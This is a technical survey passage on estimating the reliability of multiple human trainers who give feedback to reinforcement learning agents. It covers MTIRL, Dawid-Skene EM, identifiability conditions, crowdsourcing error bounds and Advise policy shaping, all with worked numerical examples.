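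The action counts as best if $M_+$ exceeds $M_- = 1 - M_+$, and the confidence in this verdict is $|M_+ - M_-|$. Each trainer who agreed with the verdict gains that much evidence of being right, and each who disagreed gains that much evidence of being wrong. Suppose trainer 1, with reliability 0.9, approves a move that trainers 2 and 3, with reliabilities 0.8 and 0.6, reject, and $\bar v$ is 0.1. The Bayesian probability is 0.60, the weighted vote gives 0.39, and their blend, $M_+$, is 0.58. The agent therefore gets a positive reward, trainer 1's evidence of being right rises by 0.16, and the other two trainers' evidence of being wrong rises by 0.16 each.

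To save the trainers' time, the system also stores all answers for each pair of state and action. When the agent returns to a pair, the system recomputes the verdict from the stored answers with the latest reliabilities, and asks the trainers again with probability 1 minus the confidence. After a first vote of three against two among new trainers, the confidence is 0.2. If the reliabilities have barely changed by the next visit, the system asks again with probability 0.8 and adds the new answers to the old ones. This works well if a trainer's second answer is independent of their first. But a trainer with a settled misconception will give the same wrong answer twice, and the system will count it as further evidence.

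### The two MTIRL experiments

The first experiment tested only the merging of answers. Fifty simulated trainers each had a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 two-way questions, so each question got about five answers. Guo and colleagues tested 50 values of the trainers' mean reliability, from 0.51 to 1, and six values of the standard deviation, from 0 to 0.5, and ran each setting 100 times. The blend was the most accurate method in almost every setting, and both it and the pure Bayesian method beat the voting methods on average once the standard deviation exceeded 0.2. Simple voting did slightly better when all trainers were equally reliable and their reliability was below 0.75. This is expected, because any differences estimated between equally reliable trainers are noise. Guo and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice. Of the 900 statistical comparisons between the blend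 and its three rivals, only 487 showed a significant difference.

In the second experiment, an agent learned to cross a 10×10 grid with cliffs. It used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each action value using the action the agent takes next. Five simulated trainers, whose reliabilities had a standard deviation of 0.2, answered every query. Guo and colleagues took the answers from a solution they had computed beforehand. They compared the re-asking rule with asking only once about each pair and with asking after every move.

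With mean reliabilities between 0.55 and 0.9, re-asking brought the agent closer to the best solution than asking after every move or asking only once. Outside that range, the three methods did about equally well. Only 38 of the 100 statistical tests reached significance. Asking after every move took about ten times as many queries and still did worse, because a later verdict could overwrite a correct one. Asking only once left the agent running in circles after a wrong verdict, so it needed almost twice as many steps when the mean reliability was below 0.8. At a mean reliability of 0.7, the agent got about 90% of the way to the best solution with five trainers and about 70% with one.

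### When the verdict grades the trainers

MTIRL and EM both score each trainer against a verdict that the trainer helped to decide, but EM keeps track of the probability that the verdict is wrong. If the verdict has probability 0.58, EM credits a trainer who agreed with it with 0.58 of a right answer and 0.42 of a wrong one. MTIRL credits the same trainer with 0.16 of a right answer and no wrong answer. The difference between right and wrong is 0.16 in both methods, but the total is much smaller in MTIRL, which pushes its estimates away from 0.5. A trainer who always sided with verdicts of probability 0.58 would approach a reliability of 1 under MTIRL and 0.58 under EM.

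Suppose MTIRL has reached the true reliabilities of the three trainers from before, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and hardly any uncertainty remains. Trainer 1 now outvotes the other two combined, so MTIRL always treats trainer 1's answer as correct. It therefore collects only favourable evidence about trainer 1, whose estimated reliability rises towards 1. The estimates for trainers 2 and 3 settle at 0.74 and 0.58, the rates at which they agree with trainer 1. EM's estimates stay at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, because EM gives trainer 1 only 60% credit when both others disagree.

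In this case the verdicts are still as good as they can be, and only the estimates are wrong. But the same process can also favor the wrong trainer. Suppose lucky early answers lead to estimates of 0.95 for trainer 2, 0.7 for trainer 1 and 0.6 for trainer 3. Trainer 2 then wins every disagreement, and later answers don't correct the mistake. The agent's rewards are correct 80% of the time, compared with 87.6% under a plain majority vote. Mistakes that trainers share enter the verdict in the same way and raise the estimates of everyone who makes them.

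Guo and colleagues report how many questions the system answered correctly and how well the agent did, but they don't compare the estimated reliabilities with the true ones, so their experiments can't show how often this happens. The early reliance on voting should make a bad start less likely, as should a pool of 50 trainers, where no single person decides many questions. The danger is greater with five trainers who answer everything, as in the grid. Giving fractional credit, as EM does, would be an easy fix, since the system already computes $M_+$ for every verdict.

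### After MTIRL

*Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision Making* (Guo, 2023), a short outline of doctoral research, is the direct sequel. It applies the same blend and the same confidence-weighted evidence to any series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and adds a rule for choosing whom to ask by weighing each adviser's cost against the value of a correct decision. Guo reports that this beat two rival methods in simulation. He also objects to maximum-likelihood estimates such as EM's because on small data sets they can be far from the true reliabilities and mislead later decisions. This is a fair objection to EM without a prior, but the imaginary answers described above largely fix the problem. Guo's method still scores advisers against its own decisions and handles only two possible answers, though he names questions with more than two as future work.

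## When the answers are enough to determine each trainer's reliability

With 100 shared questions, the three trainers' agreement rates were too noisy to distinguish trainer 3 from someone guessing. More questions would have fixed that, but not if there had been only two trainers, because different pairs of reliabilities can produce the same agreement rate.

A parameter is *identifiable* if no other value of it would produce the same distribution of answers. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) frames this as whether someone who knew the exact distribution of the observations could, in principle, work out the parameters. If a parameter is not identifiable, no estimator can reliably recover it, however much data there is. EM will still stop at one of the equally good solutions, depending on where it started,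 and the result will look like any other estimate.

### Counting equations and unknowns

When $M$ trainers each approve or reject a move, there are $2^M$ possible patterns of answers. The probabilities of these patterns add up to one, so even unlimited data give at most $2^M - 1$ independent numbers. If each trainer has an unknown sensitivity and specificity, and an unknown share $\pi$ of the moves is good, there are $2M + 1$ unknowns.

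| Trainers | Free probabilities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Two trainers' answers therefore aren't enough to determine this model, or even the simpler one in which each trainer has a single reliability and half of the moves are good. In the simpler model, every trainer approves half of the moves whatever their skill, so the only informative number is the rate at which the two agree, and it gives only the product $u_1u_2$. Bonald and Combes show that adding trainers who guess doesn't help, because the probability of every pattern of answers still depends only on that product.

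If the share $\pi$ of good moves is not one half, approval rates also carry information about the trainers' skills. With approvals coded as +1 and rejections as −1, a trainer with skill $u_k$ has an average verdict of $(2\pi - 1)u_k$. Suppose a quarter of the moves are good and two trainers have skills 0.8 and 0.6. Their average verdicts are −0.4 and −0.3, and their rate of agreement gives $u_1u_2 = 0.48$. Then $(2\pi-1)^2 = (-0.4)(-0.3)/0.48 = 0.25$, so $2\pi-1$ is ±0.5, and dividing the average verdicts by it gives both skills up to a common sign. This works only if each trainer is equally likely to err on good and bad moves, because leniency also changes a trainer's approval rate.

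Researchers still run Dawid and Skene's method on two sources of labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to the output of two language models that sorted code comments into categories. With four categories, for example, two full confusion matrices and the category frequencies make 27 unknowns, but the joint distribution of the two models' labels has only 15 free probabilities, so a whole range of matrices fits the labels equally well. The study started EM from 400 comments that people had labelled and used a prior that favours correct answers, so its estimates must depend heavily on those human labels and that prior.

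Having at least as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee that the unknowns can be determined. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no answers. It has 14 unknowns and 15 free probabilities, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns produce the same distribution of answers.

### Three trainers with two kinds of error

For three trainers the count is seven against seven, and here the equations do have a solution. Code an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, and let $d_k$ be trainer $k$'s approval rate on good moves minus the approval rate on bad moves. For each pair of trainers, the agent computes the covariance $s_{ij}$, the average product of their deviations from their own approval rates. It also computes $t$, the average product of all three deviations. If the trainers err independently,

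$$s_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_i d_j, \qquad t = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,d_1 d_2 d_3$$

The skills cancel in the following ratio, which leaves an equation for $\pi$ alone:

$$\frac{t^2}{s_{12}\,s_{13}\,s_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a quarter of the moves are good. Trainers 1 and 2 have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on good and bad moves alike, and trainer 3 is the lenient one from before, who approves 95% of good moves and 40% of bad ones. Then $s_{12} = 0.09$, $s_{13} = 0.0825$, $s_{23} = 0.0619$ and $t = 0.02475$. The ratio is 1.33, so $\pi$ is either 0.25 or 0.75. Next,

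$$d_3^2 = \frac{s_{13}\,s_{23}}{s_{12}\,\pi(1-\pi)} = 0.3025$$

so $d_3$ is 0.55 or −0.55. Trainer 3 approves 53.75% of all moves. With $\pi = 0.25$ and $d_3 = 0.55$, the approval rate on good moves is $0.5375 + 0.75 \times 0.55 = 0.95$ and on bad moves $0.5375 - 0.25 \times 0.55 = 0.40$, as it should be. The other solution calls three quarters of the moves good and has trainer 3 approving 40% of the good moves and 95% of the bad ones. It is the same solution with the words "good" and "bad" exchanged.

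The calculation fails if one trainer's approvals don't depend on the truth. Two of the covariances are then zero, and the other two trainers' reliability can't be determined, just as if they were the only trainers. Three trainers' answers also can't be used to test the model, because it has seven unknowns and the answers supply only seven probabilities. If the trainers share mistakes, the model can fit their answers perfectly and still give wrong estimates. Adding a fourth trainer gives six more probabilities than unknowns, which makes a check possible.

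### Recommendations and Kruskal's theorem

For questions with more than two possible answers, the main result is a theorem that Kruskal proved in the 1970s and Allman and colleagues apply to models of this kind. Each trainer's score is the largest number $I$ such that any $I$ rows of their confusion matrix are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. If there are $r$ possible truths, each of them occurs, and three trainers' scores add up to at least $2r + 2$, then the distribution of answers determines every matrix and how often each truth occurs, but not which truth is which.

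With verdicts, $r$ is 2 and the trainers' scores must total at least 6. Each trainer scores 2 unless they approve good and bad moves equally often. For recommendations among four actions, the scores must total at least 10, and three trainers can score up to 12. A trainer who always swaps left and right scores the full 4, since each answer still points to a different truth. A trainer who can't tell left from right has two identical rows and scores only 1. With two perfect colleagues the total is then 9, so the theorem no longer applies, though the parameters might still be identifiable because the condition is only sufficient. The theorem also requires every truth to occur. Left and down never do in the nine-square world, so no number of trainers can determine their rows.

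Allman and colleagues use the theorem to prove *generic* identifiability. Some parameter values remain ambiguous, such as those of a trainer who guesses, but they form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would fall outside it. This result is less reassuring for trainers, because guessers are common and near-guessers cause almost as much difficulty in a finite sample.

More trainers can make up for less informative answers, because the theorem still applies if the trainers are split into three teams and each team's set of answers is treated as a single answer. If the answers are yes or no, $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil + 1$ trainers suffice in the generic case. For example, five trainers would be enough if moves came in four grades of quality ($r = 4$).

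### The sign ambiguity

EM could settle on a solution with every truth reversed, because changing the sign of every skill leaves all the products $u_iu_j$, and so the agreement rates, unchanged. Allman and colleagues regard this kind of relabelling as harmless for most purposes. It is harmless when sorting bacteria into unnamed groups, but an agent has to know which of the two groups contains the good moves.

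The usual solution is to assume a reliable majority. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a positive sum of the skills, as Bonald and Combes do. The sum can be negative even when most trainers have positive skill. For example, if three trainers have skill 0.1 and one has skill −0.8, the sum is −0.5, and a method that assumes a positive sum will reverse every answer.

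Ma and colleagues also simulated what happens when the condition fails. When most workers were unreliable, their method got about 97% of the labels wrong, while a vote using the workers' true skills got 3% wrong. The method had recovered the structure almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. When good and bad workers were about evenly balanced, the error averaged 60% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 49 points, which is what six reversed runs and four correct ones would give.

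*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) finds the same ambiguity in comparisons, since reversing the reward and every trainer's trust together leaves every predicted choice unchanged. It also assumes that most trainers are reliable.

A known share of good moves can replace the majority, provided that it isn't one half. In states with one best action out of four, an agent that moves at random picks the best action a quarter of the time. That rules out the solution with $\pi = 0.75$ in the example above, and it would do so even if the agent knew only that fewer than half of its moves were good. With the exact share, one trainer is enough. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, discuss an estimator that uses only $f$, the fraction of moves a trainer approves:

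$$\hat p = \frac{f - (1 - \pi)}{2\pi - 1}$$

A trainer with reliability 0.9 approves $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 30\%$ of the random agent's moves, and the formula returns $(0.30 - 0.75)/(-0.5) = 0.9$. The formula is fragile, though. The lenient trainer approves 53.75% of the moves and gets an estimate of 0.425, below the 0.5 of a guesser, although 69% of that trainer's verdicts are right. The denominator also shrinks to zero as $\pi$ approaches one half, which happens at some point as a learning agent improves from random moves to good ones.

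Other kinds of outside information also work. If the agent knows that one particular informative trainer is right more often than wrong, the signs of the agreement products determine whether each of the others is also right more often than wrong, as long as shared questions connect them to the known trainer. Test questions or the agent's own rewards can serve the same purpose.

Recommendations have an advantage here if errors are spread evenly over the wrong actions. With four actions, Ma and colleagues' skill measure runs from −1/3 for a trainer who is always wrong to 1 for one who is always right. A trainer who is right more than half of the time has skill above 1/3. The reversed solution would give that trainer a skill below −1/3, which is impossible, so one such trainer is enough to rule it out.

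### Which trainers have to share questions

Trainers seldom all answer the same questions. A graph can show whether their answers overlap enough, with a point for each trainer and a link between any two who have answered many of the same questions. Ma and colleagues prove that, when each trainer has a single reliability and the agent has no prior knowledge of the true answers, the agent can recover the size of every trainer's skill if and only if each connected group of trainers contains a loop with an odd number of links.

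Four trainers in a ring show why. Trainer 1 shares questions with trainer 2, trainer 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. Here are two possible sets of reliabilities:

| Trainer | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In both versions, trainer 1 agrees with trainers 2 and 4 on 74% of questions, and trainer 3 agrees with trainers 2 and 4 on 56%, so the agent can't even tell whether trainer 1 is better or worse than trainer 2. Version B is version A with the skills of trainers 1 and 3 multiplied by 0.75 and those of trainers 2 and 4 divided by 0.75. Every link joins a multiplied skill to a divided one, so their product stays the same. Any other factor that keeps all the skills between −1 and 1 would also leave the products unchanged.

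Suppose trainers 2 and 4 also share some questions. They agree on 68% of them in version A and 82% in version B, so this diagonal link distinguishes the two versions. Trainers 1, 2 and 4 now form a triangle, and in version A the three-trainer formula gives $u_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64$. In general, the multiply-and-divide trick works only if trainers alternate between the two kinds around every loop. On a loop of odd length, the first and last trainers are neighbours of the same kind, so the trick changes how often they agree.

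Ordinary schedules can have the same defect as the ring. Suppose each question goes to one trainer from the day shift and one from the night shift. Every link then joins a day trainer to a night trainer, so there is no odd loop, however many trainers and questions there are. The agent could raise its skill estimates for the whole day shift and lower those for the night shift without changing any predicted agreement rate. Occasionally giving the same question to two day trainers fixes this.

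Questions shared with a trainer who guesses at random don't count as a link, because the guesser's answers carry no information about the other trainer's skill. If two groups never share questions, each has its own sign ambiguity, so the agent needs a reliable majority in both groups. This is a stronger assumption than one reliable majority overall.

Networks that meet the condition can still differ in how accurate the estimates are guaranteed to be. Ma and colleagues' error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the network's signless Laplacian, which depends on the network's shape. With equal overlaps, this eigenvalue is 1 for a triangle and about 0.08 for a ring of eleven trainers, so this factor alone makes the bound about twelve times weaker for the ring. A few triangles are therefore more useful than one long loop.

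To determine full confusion matrices, methods based on Kruskal's theorem need triples of trainers who answered the same question. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* shows that pairs can suffice if, for each possible answer, some trainer almost never gives it wrongly. When the answers are verdicts on moves, this requires someone who hardly ever approves a bad move and someone who hardly ever rejects a good one. Nobody has to know who these people are, but the other trainers have to share questions with them, so the paper recommends assigning questions so that every pair of trainers overlaps. Pairs also need less data, because measuring a three-way pattern as accurately as a two-way one takes at least *K* times as many joint answers, where *K* is the number of possible answers.

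### One best action, one trainer

Reinforcement learning has some structure that most crowdsourcing lacks. Each state has a set of questions, one per action, and if exactly one action in each state is best, the correct answer to one question limits what the others can be.

Suppose one trainer judges each of three actions in a state many times, approving the first 80% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If the first action is best, a reliability of 0.8 explains all three rates. If the second were best, the trainer's reliability would be 0.2, and the trainer would approve the third action 80% of the time instead of 20%. The third action can't be best for the same reason. One trainer's approval rates therefore determine both the best action and the trainer's reliability, without any other trainer's answers. A trainer with a reliability of 0.2 would give rates of 20%, 80% and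 80%, and the best action would still be the one whose rate differs from the other two.

A few verdicts are enough when the trainer is this reliable. If the trainer judges each of the three actions ten times and approves them eight, two and two times, the correct explanation is about 180 times as likely as the best rival, in which another action is best and the trainer's reliability is 0.4.

Yamagata and colleagues build this assumption into their method. For trainer reliability $C$, and with $\Delta(s,a)$ for approvals minus rejections of action $a$ in state $s$, their agent gives each action a weight of

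$$C^{\Delta(s,a)}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta(s,j)}$$

Approving any other action thus counts against $a$. Their agent also uses its own experience to estimate $C$, so their single-trainer experiments don't test how well it could estimate $C$ from the verdicts alone.

The argument fails when there are only two actions. If the approval rates are 0.8 and 0.2, either the first action is best and the trainer is right 80% of the time, or the second is best and the trainer is right 20% of the time. Reversing the verdicts still leaves one best action, whereas with three actions it would leave two. The known-share formula fails for the same reason, since the share of best actions is one half.

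Ties do more damage because they can make the agent confident in a wrong answer. If two of three actions are equally good, a trainer with reliability 0.8 approves each of them 80% of the time and the third 20% of the time. An agent that expects one best action will conclude that the third is best and that the trainer is right only 20% of the time. In square a1 of the grid, where up and right are both best, the approval rates for up, right, down and left are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Such an agent would find four explanations that fit equally well. Either up or right is best and the trainer's reliability is 0.65, or down or left is best and it is 0.35. The other six squares each have a single best action, so the agent can determine the trainer's reliability from them. But even if it pools evidence across squares, it must allow for ties to interpret a1 correctly.

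People may also repeat their mistakes. The argument treats repeated verdicts on the same action as independent, but a trainer who is convinced that left is the right move everywhere will approve left every time and reject everything else. The agent sees approval rates of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and concludes that left is best and the trainer is always right. Looking at more states doesn't help, because this trainer approves exactly a quarter of all actions, as a perfect one would, so the known-share formula also returns a reliability of 1. Yamagata and colleagues' simulated trainers draw a new error each time, so their experiments don't cover this case. With people, a second trainer who doesn't share the conviction would probably be more useful than more verdicts from the first.

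### How many trainers and how many questions

Asking more questions helps the agent estimate each trainer's reliability, but the number of trainers who answer a question limits how well the agent can know the correct answer. Even if the agent knew the reliabilities exactly, combining the answers of the three trainers with reliabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would give the right answer only 90% of the time.

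Gao and colleagues worked out the second limit. For large groups with known reliabilities, the best possible error rate falls roughly as $e^{-S}$, where $S$ adds up a contribution from each trainer:

$$S = \sum_k -\ln\!\left(2\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}\right)$$

A trainer with reliability 0.9 contributes 0.51 to $S$, one at 0.8 or 0.2 contributes 0.22, and one at 0.6 contributes only 0.02, so a trainer at 0.9 contributes as much as 25 trainers at 0.6. An error rate of 1% requires an $S$ of about 4.6, or 21 trainers at 0.8. The formula overestimates the number needed for small groups, and an exact calculation shows that 13 are enough. Gao and colleagues also prove that majority voting reaches the best rate only when all trainers are equally reliable.

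For the number of questions, Zhang and colleagues prove that their method's estimates of $p_k$ are, with probability $1 - \delta$, within

$$2\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(6M/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the truth after $n$ questions that every trainer has answered. With five trainers and 95% confidence, this is ±0.28 for 1,000 questions and ±0.09 for 10,000. An agent that knew the correct answers would have a standard error of only about 0.013 after 1,000 questions, so the guarantee is very loose. It also assumes enough trainers for every label to come out right, and five people rarely are. The useful part is the rate, which is that four times as many questions halve the error.

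The rows of a confusion matrix are harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues show that no method can achieve a squared error much below 1/n, where n is the number of relevant answers. If up is the best action in 5% of questions and a trainer answers a fifth of them, 1,000 questions yield ten answers for that trainer's "up" row.

Bonald and Combes separate the number of questions needed to find the size of the skills from the number needed to find their sign. For the sign, the number their guarantee requires grows as $n/(\alpha^2 a^2 b^2)$, up to a logarithm, where $n$ is now the number of trainers, $\alpha$ is the fraction of questions each one answers, $a$ is their measure of how informative the best trainers are, and $b$ is the sum of all the skills. The $\alpha^2$ appears because two trainers who each answer a random quarter of the questions share only a sixteenth of them. The $b^2$ helps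 explain why EM did poorly in their simulation with 50 trainers. Raising the 46 weak trainers from about 51% to 58% correct multiplied $b$ by seven or eight, which cuts the number of questions required for the sign by a factor of 50 or more.

Published error rates on real crowdsourced labels are more favorable to these methods than Bonald and Combes's comparison in the previous section. In the table, "EM" is Zhang and colleagues' method. The last column shows results for Ma and colleagues' method, which fits the skills to the agreement products and gives more weight to pairs with more shared questions.

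| Data set | Answers per question | Majority vote | EM | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 39 | 24.1% | 10.1% | not tested |
| RTE | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Temp | 10 | 6.4% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Dog | 9 | 19.6% | 16.9% | 16.6% |
| Web | 6 | 26.9% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| TREC | 5 | 34.9% | 29.8% | not tested |

EM's errors on Bird and RTE are less than half of those that Bonald and Combes reported. They stopped EM after ten rounds, whereas Zhang and colleagues fitted full confusion matrices and ran it until it converged. Either difference could contribute to the gap. Zhang and colleagues also raised very small matrix entries to a minimum value, and they found that the error after one round was sensitive to that choice. Weighting therefore seems to help on most of these sets, but the gain depends on fitting details that the method's name doesn't specify.

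*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which each item received three, five or seven votes, about as many answers per question as an agent with a handful of trainers would have. Averaged over 60 runs, Dawid and Skene's method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting did. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. The paper attributes the advantage to the method's full error profile for each annotator. That plausibly explains the last result, but each annotator in the main simulation had a single accuracy, so the gain there probably came from weighting annotators better. The simulated errors also satisfied the method's independence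 assumption, so these figures are closer to a best case than to a forecast for real trainers.

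## Estimating reliability while the agent also learns from reward

The methods described so far estimate trainers' reliability only from their answers. An agent that also receives rewards can learn which actions are good and compare each trainer's judgments with that experience. A trainer who keeps approving moves that lose points is probably unreliable, even if nobody else has judged those moves. The work that uses this idea builds on Advise, a 2013 algorithm by Griffith and colleagues that requires the trainer's reliability to be known in advance.

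### How Advise combines verdicts with experience

Advise introduced the weights that Yamagata and colleagues later adopted, which assume one best action per state. With $\Delta(s,a)$ again standing for approvals minus disapprovals, and a trainer of reliability $C$, the probability that $a$ is the best action is proportional to

$$C^{\Delta(s,a)}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta(s,j)}$$

Erskine and colleagues use a shorter form, $C^{\Delta(s,a)}(1-C)^{-\Delta(s,a)}$, which is the same as $\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta(s,a)}$. The two look different but give the same probabilities, because the first can be rewritten as

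$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta(s,a)}\times(1-C)^{\sum_{j}\Delta(s,j)}$$

The second factor now includes the verdicts on all the actions, so it is the same for every action and cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Each approval therefore multiplies an action's weight by the odds that the trainer is right, and each disapproval divides it by the same odds.

The scaled weights are the trainer's policy, $\pi_F$. The agent learns its own policy, $\pi_R$, from its rewards. Advise multiplies the two policies action by action and rescales the product, which is the correct way to combine two sources that err independently.

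After the agent has tried each move once in square b1 of the nine-square world, its table holds −5.5 for up and −0.5 for the other three moves. Many agents turn such a table into a policy with the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$, here 1.5, controls how strongly the agent prefers the higher values. A trainer with reliability 0.8, whose odds of being right are 4 to 1, has once approved the move right and once disapproved the move down.

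| Action | $\Delta$ | Trainer's weight | Trainer's policy | Agent's policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | +1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| left | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| up | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| down | −1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The agent has learned about the pit, which the trainer has never commented on, but it can't tell whether right or down is the better move. The trainer can, and the combined policy uses both pieces of information.

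Assuming that only one action is best strengthens the effect of each verdict. Griffith and colleagues also give a formula for the case where several actions may be best, $C^{\Delta}/(C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta})$, which uses only the verdicts on the action itself. With that formula, the trainer's policy in b1 would be 0.40 for right, 0.25 each for left and up, and 0.10 for down. In their reply to the reviewers, they say they chose the stronger assumption because they expected people to favour one action far more often than equally good ones.

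Multiplication reduces an unreliable trainer's influence because the trainer's policy already includes the trainer's reliability. When $C$ is near 0.5, every weight is close to 1, so the product is nearly the agent's own policy. This answers one reviewer's objection that multiplication gives both policies equal weight even when the trainer is much less reliable than the agent.

By the same formula, a trainer who is usually wrong is as useful as one who is usually right. Replacing $C$ by $1-C$ inverts the odds, and reversing every verdict changes the sign of every $\Delta$, so doing both leaves all the weights unchanged. A trainer with reliability 0.2 who disapproved of right and approved of down would therefore produce exactly the table above, provided that the agent knows the reliability is 0.2. An agent that assumed 0.8 would give right a probability of 0.05 and down 0.76.

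### The cost of assuming the wrong reliability

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with simulated trainers in Pac-Man and Frogger, on a scale where 0 is the reward of an agent without advice and 1 is the most it could earn. When the trainer was always right and judged every move, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, and the best of three other methods, which turn the trainer's verdicts into rewards, scored 0.58. When the trainer was right only 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing, Advise scored −0.01, about the same as an agent without advice, and the other methods scored between −0.33 and −2.87. But in these tests they gave Advise the trainer's true reliability and left the other methods with settings tuned for a perfect trainer.

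They then tested how Advise performs when its estimate of the trainer's reliability is wrong. The trainer had a reliability of 0.8 and judged half of the moves, and the agent assumed 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. When it assumed 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without advice. The odds at 0.55 are only 1.22 to 1, so it takes about seven approvals to move the policy as far as one approval should.

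The agent learned faster when it assumed a reliability of 1.0 than when it assumed the true value. At 1.0, a single mistaken "wrong" can rule out the best action, but this probably did little harm here because verdicts were frequent and the correct ones soon outnumbered the mistakes. Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a poor final policy when verdicts are rare, and they recommend the closest overestimate of the true value. That advice is safe only for a trainer who is right more often than wrong.

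Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) also tested Advise with people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. They had 26 volunteers judge recorded Pac-Man moves and assumed a reliability of 0.7 for all of them. On one board, the average score over 1,000 games of learning was 426 without advice, 444 with a simulated trainer and 462 with the volunteers. On a harder board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated trainer knew one winning strategy and disapproved of good moves that belonged to others, while the volunteers accepted several strategies. Scoring the volunteers against the simulated trainer's answers would therefore have lowered their estimated reliability because of the judgments that made them more useful.

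Cederborg and colleagues did not try to find out which volunteers were more or less reliable than 0.7. Griffith and colleagues had named estimating $C$ during learning as the main task for future work.

### Judging each trainer against the agent

*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for estimating trainers' reliability while the agent also learns from reward, which Yamagata and colleagues refined in 2021. The method estimates each trainer's reliability separately for each state-action pair, then averages these estimates into one number per trainer.

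For one pair, let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the number of times the trainer approved and disapproved the action, so that $\Delta = h^+ - h^-$. The method is again EM, but the prior probability that the action is best comes from the agent's own policy. The 2019 version is simpler and starts from $C = 0.5$.

1. *Infer the truth.* The probability that the action is the best one is

$$P_1 = \frac{\pi_R\, C^{\Delta}}{\pi_R\, C^{\Delta} + (1-\pi_R)(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

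2. *Re-estimate the reliability.* Approvals count as correct in proportion to $P_1$, and disapprovals in proportion to $1-P_1$:

$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + (1-P_1)h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

Suppose a trainer has approved the action right in b1 three times and disapproved it once, and the agent's experience gives right a probability of 0.9. The first round gives $P_1 = 0.9$ and $C = 0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$. The second round raises $C$ to 0.74, where it stays.

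If the agent has no experience and gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25, the same four verdicts lead to an estimate of 0.27. The trainer has mostly approved an action that is probably not the best, so without further information the trainer is more likely to be poor than good. In general, the trainer's verdicts determine how far the estimate is from 0.5, and the agent's policy determines whether it is above or below.

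The 2021 version also uses the trainer's verdicts on the other actions in the state. This should help, because a trainer who approves one action out of four and rejects the rest reveals both the best action and the trainer's reliability. But the printed formulas use a separate reliability for each action, which makes the inference go wrong. Suppose the trainer judges each move in b1 ten times, approving the move right eight times and each other move twice, and the agent has no preference among the moves. Starting from a reliability of 0.5, the first round gives 0.35 for the verdicts on right and 0.65 for the rest. The second round then nearly rules out right. With one reliability for all four actions, the first round would give 0.575, and the second would give right a probability of 93%.

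What protects the method is that it gives little weight to states where the agent has learned nothing. After each move, it updates the trainer's overall reliability with the estimate for the pair that the agent has just experienced:

$$C \leftarrow C + \alpha\,(C_{s,a} - C), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{s,a}}{\lambda_{s,a}+\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda_{s,a}$ is the precision (one divided by the expected squared error) of the new estimate, and $\lambda$ is the precision of the running average. If the two errors are independent, this step size minimizes the expected squared error of the new average. Afterwards $\lambda$ becomes $0.98\lambda + \lambda_{s,a}$.

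Nobody can calculate the true precision of $C_{s,a}$, so Yamagata and colleagues substitute the sum of the absolute action values in the state, multiplied by the number of verdicts the trainer has given there. In b1, the values −5.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 give a sum of 7, so four verdicts make $\lambda_{s,a} = 28$. If $\lambda$ is 56, the step size is one third, and an estimate of 0.74 for the pair moves an overall reliability of 0.60 to about 0.65. Before any reward arrives, all the values are zero and so is the step size, so the misleading 0.27 from above would have no effect. If every new estimate had the same precision, the step size would level off at about 2%. The 2019 version used a cruder rule that kept the step size around one sixteenth however much evidence the agent had gathered.

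This rough stand-in works only if the action values start at or near zero, as Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures how large the values are, not how much they differ, so a state where every move is worth 400 points gets a high weight even though the agent has no preference there. The independence assumption also fails whenever the agent returns to a familiar state, because the update averages in the same verdicts again.

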